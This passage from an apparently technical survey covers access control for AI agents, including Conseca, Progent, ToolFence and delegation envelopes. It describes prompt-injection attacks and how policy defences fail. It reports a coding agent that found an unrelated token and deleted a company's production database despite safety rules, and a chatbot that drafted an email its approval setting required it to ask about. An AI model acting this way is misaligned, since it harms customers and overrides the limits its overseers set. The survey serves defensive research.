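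The evaluation consists of two case studies. In the first, an agent could look at the history of a tic-tac-toe game only after the user had granted read access, and could delete games only after a further grant. In the second, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read June 2026 did not let the agent read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user allowed that specific booking, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The permissions had the same effect whether the agent called the services directly or used a browser.

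Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose, so the case studies show that the checks work as designed. They don't show how many ordinary tasks AC4A would interrupt, how many permissions users would have to grant, or how often developers would get the mappings wrong.

AC4A narrows which resources the agent can reach but leaves some other gaps in a scope. It has no conditions on amounts, so a $200 purchase limit needs its own entry in the tree. Permissions last until somebody removes them. If Dana lets the assistant change one appointment, it can later use the same permission to delete another on the same day. Removing that permission may not be enough, since a broader one for the whole year may still cover that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest single-use permissions for future work and leave open how to find the right permissions for a task.

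### The deletion of PocketOS's data

A token with far more access than its purpose required allowed a coding agent to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the company's agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting some stored data. In an unrelated file, it found a token for Railway, the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's data, and deleted the database with a single call. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

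Railway confirmed the main points. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. But the steps for creating a token didn't make the difference obvious, and the easiest option was the broadest token. The third cause of excess is therefore that the service offered a finer permission but nobody chose it.

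Besides the token's breadth, another problem was that deletions through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, while users could undo deletions made in the dashboard for 48 hours. The backups also seemed to be gone, but Railway kept separate copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the founder's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

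Access rules could have prevented the loss in at least two ways. If the token had been limited to the staging environment, Railway should have refused a call to delete production data, whatever the agent believed it was deleting. Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would also have worked. Instructions to the agent were no substitute for either measure, since the loss happened even though, according to the founder, PocketOS had configured the agent with explicit safety rules.

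Rules of this kind would not have corrected the agent's judgement. Deleting data was a bad way to fix a credential problem, and the agent could still have wiped the test environment with a staging token. As Abdelwahab describes them, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much they cover, not in which operations they allow. An agent with a legitimate job in one production environment might therefore hold a token limited to that environment and still be able to delete its database. Preventing this requires a separate permission for deletion. If the job includes deleting old data, a separate permission won't stop the agent from picking the wrong database, and only a delay or a backup will limit the damage.

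Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol, where tokens are short-lived, the user selects the projects, and the agent has a fixed set of tools. This would have kept the token off the disk and could have limited the agent to fewer projects. But a fixed tool can still do harm when the agent calls it with the wrong arguments, and a user who selects a project can't foresee every call the agent will make in it. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent connected this way cannot go rogue.

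## Deriving permissions from a task

When a user selects a project for an agent in advance, the agent gets the rights to do everything it might do there. The alternative is to work out which rights the task needs, and for how long. In 1997, Roshan Thomas and Ravi Sandhu proposed *task-based authorization* for office procedures such as paying an invoice. An ordinary permission consists of a subject, an object and a right. They added the step of work that the permission belongs to and the number of times the holder may use it. The permission starts with the step and expires when the step ends or the holder has used it that many times.

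Dana's assistant could then read the records only while writing the draft, and would gain the right to send one email after the review. A monitor that only checks each call against the current rights does not achieve this. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each action correctly from maintaining least privilege over a right's whole lifetime. An agent can pass every check and still hold rights long after it last needed them.

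Thomas and Sandhu's approach works best when somebody knows the steps beforehand. Invoices go through the same steps every time, so a designer can attach rights to each step. Dana's assistant chooses its steps as it works, and the rights it needs depend on its choices.

### One task, several sets of rights

Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for a report like Dana's:

| | Local plan | Hosted plan |
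|---|---|---|
| Data the assistant reads | The approved records | A broader dataset |
| Where the analysis runs | On the company's own computer | At an outside analysis service |
| Rights needed besides writing the draft and mailing it | Read the approved records, run a script | Read the broader dataset, upload it |
| Who receives the data | Nobody outside the company, apart from the report's recipient | The analysis service as well |

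The hosted plan may need all its permissions. In that case, a program that removes unnecessary permissions would remove none, even though Dana could get her report without uploading anything. Least privilege therefore has to apply to the choice of plan too.

Let Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*. *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and *G* is the set that the current grant covers. Zhou and Zhang's condition is that the agent should look for a plan

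π ∈ Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

If Dana's grant covers the approved records and local scripts but no uploads, only the local plan qualifies. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a wider grant or offer a more modest report. If the grant covers neither scripts nor uploads, for example, Dana has to choose between letting the agent run code on a company computer and letting another company see the data. Neither set of rights contains the other, so the task has no unique least set.

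Fixing the plan doesn't always solve this. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows. For example, a program that reads project metadata in Google's BigQuery database can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including 144 that change something. The other allows 565 operations in 27 services, but only 61 of them change anything. Neither is the least grant, because the first has a narrower reach but the second can do less damage to data. Xu found no unique least grant for 3.2 percent of tasks built from Google's tables and about 30 percent of those built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook and Teams. The tasks were derived from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real work could differ.

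Agents don't reliably choose low-privilege plans by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time, although a less privileged one would have been enough. The paper proposes making privilege a variable that the agent considers while planning.

### Conseca: a policy from trusted context

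Several systems use a language model to turn the request into rules and a conventional program to enforce them. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe one called Conseca, which works as follows:

1. The developer decides which information to trust. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, the date, known email addresses and the names of files, but not the contents of files or emails.
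2. A separate model receives the request, the trusted information and the tools' documentation. For each tool call, it states whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable, and why.
3. A program checks every proposed call against these rules. If it refuses one, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send mail only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting any email. Even a plausible policy like this can block part of the task, because the subject rule would stop the agent from replying to an urgent message headed "Server down". Text-matching patterns also need care, since one that looks for "@work.com" anywhere in an address would also accept "eve@work.com.evil.org".

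Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The attack was a single email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails, and Conseca blocked this. One attack is too few to estimate a success rate, but the test shows that a policy written for the task can block such an action while only slightly reducing the number of tasks completed.

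### Progent: rules that need approval to grow

Conseca fixes its policy before the agent reads anything, but some tasks only become clear later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in Alice's email. At first, Progent's policy allows only a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model therefore proposes new rules for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name.

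Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Before a new policy takes effect, a solver compares it with the old one. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed, the change is a narrowing and applies at once. A change that allows any new call is an expansion and needs approval. For example, if a message tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model that updates the policy writes a rule permitting this, an approver can still refuse the change because the old policy blocked that call.

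Shi and colleagues' informal definition counts a change as an expansion only if the new set of calls is strictly larger. It therefore misses swaps, such as replacing the permitted recipient Alice with Eve, which change the set without enlarging it. The guarantee requires the solver to send such swaps for approval too.

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, a benchmark that also includes attacks on an agent's memory. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates needed approval.

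### Choosing from the scopes a service offers

MiniScope selects from the permissions, or scopes, that services already offer, whereas Conseca and Progent write their own rules. MiniScope starts from a proposed plan and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, with broad scopes above the narrower ones they contain. A solver then looks for the least permissive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The user approves the result, and the agent never holds the reusable credentials.

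Given the hosted plan for Dana's report, the solver would include the right to upload. Xu adds that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-weight set of permissions is unique. In the BigQuery example, the solver's choice would depend on how the designers weighted reach against the power to change data, and the user would see only the set it chose.

El Helou and colleagues (2025) proposed matching tasks to scopes by meaning. Their system, according to Zhou and Zhang, issues a token with the scopes that best fit the task's description. A bad match can leave out a scope the task needs or include one it doesn't.

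In Xu's experiments, six frontier models chose among grants that were all sufficient and minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they picked the grant that allowed the fewest operations 54.6 percent of the time. This rose to 79.9 percent when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. A system that matches tasks to scopes should therefore give the model more than names. The experiments don't show how often a model would omit a necessary scope, since every option was sufficient.

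*Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which authorises particular operations with their arguments instead of whole scopes. It divides the request into "slices" and derives from them a signed authorisation that a program checks at each call. On AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. Surapani and colleagues caution that the slicing can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader slice than the user intended.

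### ToolFence: where an argument may come from

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) controls the source of each sensitive argument to stop attacks that change only an argument, such as the account number in a payment.

Before the task starts, a model writes a list of permissions, seeing only the user's request and reviewed tool definitions. Each permission names a tool, its type of effect, how many times the agent may use it and where its arguments may come from. An argument can be an exact value from the request, a value from a particular tool's output, or a value the agent chooses freely. If the user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a bill, the amount must match the request and the recipient must come from the bill, so an account number from any other message fails the check.

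Before each tool call, a conventional program checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left, then reserves one use. It represents the task as a *Petri net*, a graph in which tokens move between places as events happen. Tool output can supply a value for an argument but can never create a token that stands for a permission. If the task needs a call that the list doesn't cover, a separate model reviews the proposed call and can add a permission for it.

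The results for an agent running on Qwen3-max were:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attack success without ToolFence | Attack success with it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, instructions in tool output | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB, injected output and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox, poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
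| AgentLAB, attacks spread over a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

When Li and colleagues switched off the checks on arguments in a test with Llama 3.3, attack success on ASB rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Removing the option to add permissions during the task reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

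The researchers also measured errors on 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposals. Checking only the tool's name let through 89 percent of the unauthorised proposals. Using all the checks together let through five of the 285 and refused no legitimate proposal. The size of the improvement partly reflects the choice of cases, because the researchers had added some in which an agent used a permission at the wrong stage or too often, the faults that two of the checks are designed to catch.

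The AgentLAB results show that the method is weakest against an attacker who spreads instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the work. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad.

### Hiding tools until the task needs them

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, take away the option of calling a dangerous tool too early. In their method, *risk-aware causal gating*, each tool has a description of the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A risky tool also has authorisation conditions. For sending email, the condition is that somebody or something trustworthy has confirmed the recipient. At each step, the system does the following:

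1. It searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the facts established so far to the goal. Each tool costs 1, plus a penalty of λ for medium risk or 4λ for high risk.
2. It takes the tools that the agent could use next in that chain and hides any risky one whose authorisation conditions are unmet.
3. If this leaves nothing, it shows a tool that can establish a missing condition. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

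With λ = 2, the setting that Iyer and Babu recommend, the penalty for a high-risk tool equals the cost of eight extra steps.

They tested this on 182 simulated tasks with a scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the required tool. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, and a quarter succeeded when the system showed only the tools needed next but ignored risk. With the gate, no attack succeeded and the agent completed every task. With λ = 0.5, attacks still failed, but the system wrongly withheld a tool in half of the tasks that needed authorisation. Seven language models gave the same result as the scripted agent, and high-risk calls fell from 25 percent to zero.

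The zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the platform doesn't offer it. Iyer and Babu also show that the defence fails if injected text can forge an authorisation condition. The gate also doesn't check the arguments of a tool call. In some of their tasks, reading an email counts as confirming the recipient, so the send tool becomes available just after the agent has read text that an attacker may have written, and that text could still change the address. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found the same gap in common agent frameworks, which by default control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call.

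### When the policy itself is wrong

In most of these systems a language model writes the rules, and the program that enforces them will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the quality of a policy is limited by how well the model understands the user's preferences, social norms and the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The proofs show that the agent will stay within the policy, but they don't show that Dana would accept everything the policy permits.

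One defence is to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy, so that an attacker can't dictate the rules. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for programming agents by limiting the agent's permissions for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. But it is hard to keep all untrusted text out. Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, for example, and a stranger who sends an attachment may be able to choose its name. Isolation also rules out policies for requests such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the policy model can't read the email.

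A user who has been deceived can make a genuine but misleading request, and no check on sources can detect the deception. All five unauthorised proposals that got past ToolFence belonged to one task, in which the user's request described the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord". ToolFence let the proposals through because the account appeared in the request, where it was supposed to be.

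Fixed outer limits are a better safeguard against a bad policy because they don't depend on the model. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines permissions chosen for the task with a ceiling for each role and a list of forbidden combinations. If *P* is the policy the model writes and *L* is the outer limit, the agent can perform only the operations in *P* ∩ *L*. Dana's company could set *L* so that no agent may upload personnel files, and no error in *P* would change that. But *L* has to allow every task agents in that role perform, so it will be much wider than any one task needs.

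Deterministic checking makes mistakes in a policy easier to find, though the policy can still be wrong. The same call always gets the same answer under the same policy, so an auditor can test the rules before the agent runs, and a solver can list what a change would newly allow. A second language model judging each call would offer neither advantage. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, since a policy that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect.

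### Do people read what they approve?

Progent and MiniScope rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. The evidence that people do this carefully is weak. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7 percent believed they read permission requests carefully. That figure may be too high, because people tend to overrate their own diligence. One participant said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users accept the vast majority of such prompts.

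In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents. None of the proposed systems combined low user effort, formally defined policies and deterministic enforcement, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The paper also cites earlier research showing that people grant too much access when they face too many prompts.

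The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 mostly either asked for approval often or gave users little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that its permission settings covered, while its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. In their test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval". A model had apparently inferred permission from their prompt, and they could not switch this off without blocking the tool. The companies may have changed these products since.

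None of this research measured whether people's approvals matched what they would have accepted after careful thought. Still, it suggests that a platform should ask users only about decisions that matter. Progent does this by asking only about expansions of an agent's permissions. Xu recommends also showing the alternatives, so Dana would see both the local and the hosted plan instead of a single request to upload data.

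### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, try to define formally how much freedom a person has approved. A *delegation envelope* is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action *a* is in the envelope if

meaning(*a*) ∧ evidence(*a*) ∧ method(*a*) ∧ authority(*a*).

The four conditions require that the action fits the task, relies on permitted sources, follows an approved procedure and falls within the agent's role. In one example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent must use the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It may hold a seat without asking if the flight is domestic, is in the same cabin and costs at most 200 more than the original. Otherwise it has to ask first. It may not buy any ticket without approval.

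Often nobody can be sure that all four conditions are true, for instance because a model inferred one of them from the request. A second version of the definition therefore allows the action if

Pr[all four conditions hold] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. An agent could draft an email with moderate confidence but would need more to send it. Like the trust ratio in *SoK*, this estimate needs a fixed limit around it.

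Armesto and Kolb show that if each revised condition implies the one it replaces, the new envelope lies inside the old one. They also add a condition on whole sequences to cover rules such as separation of duty.

Their measure of stability could be useful for policies that a model writes. It compares the envelope *D* with the envelope *D*′ that results from a small change, such as rewording the request without changing its meaning:

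1 − E[μ(*D* △ *D*′) / μ(*D* ∪ *D*′)].

Here μ measures the size of a set, E is the average over many such changes, and *D* △ *D*′ contains the actions in only one of the two envelopes. Suppose Dana's original wording permits ten emails, and a paraphrase permits eight of those and two others. The envelopes differ on 4 of 12 emails, so this paraphrase gives a stability of 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. A low score would mean that the policy depends on Dana's choice of words. The policy could still be wrong despite a high score, since a model can misunderstand every version in the same way. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

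### The same operation for a different purpose

In the Conseca test, forwarding the emails about vulnerabilities was right when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, but wrong when the user had asked it to categorise mail. The tool, recipient and messages could be identical in both cases. A rule based only on the operation must therefore allow both or deny both, which is wrong in one case. Conseca can distinguish them because it writes a new policy for each request, based on the user's goal.

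Even a policy written for one goal usually leaves the agent some choice. Suppose Dana's assistant produces two drafts, both based only on the approved records. One leads with a delay that the partner firm needs to know about, and the other mentions it in a footnote. The policy allows either draft, because mailing it would use the right tool, the right recipient and the single permitted email. Dana could add a rule that the delay must come first, but the drafts could still differ in what they leave out or how clearly they explain the delay. In the AIOracle model, people make this kind of judgement.

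If Dana approved one finished text, a monitor could enforce her choice exactly by refusing every other text. But she would first have to read the drafts and decide which one served her purpose.
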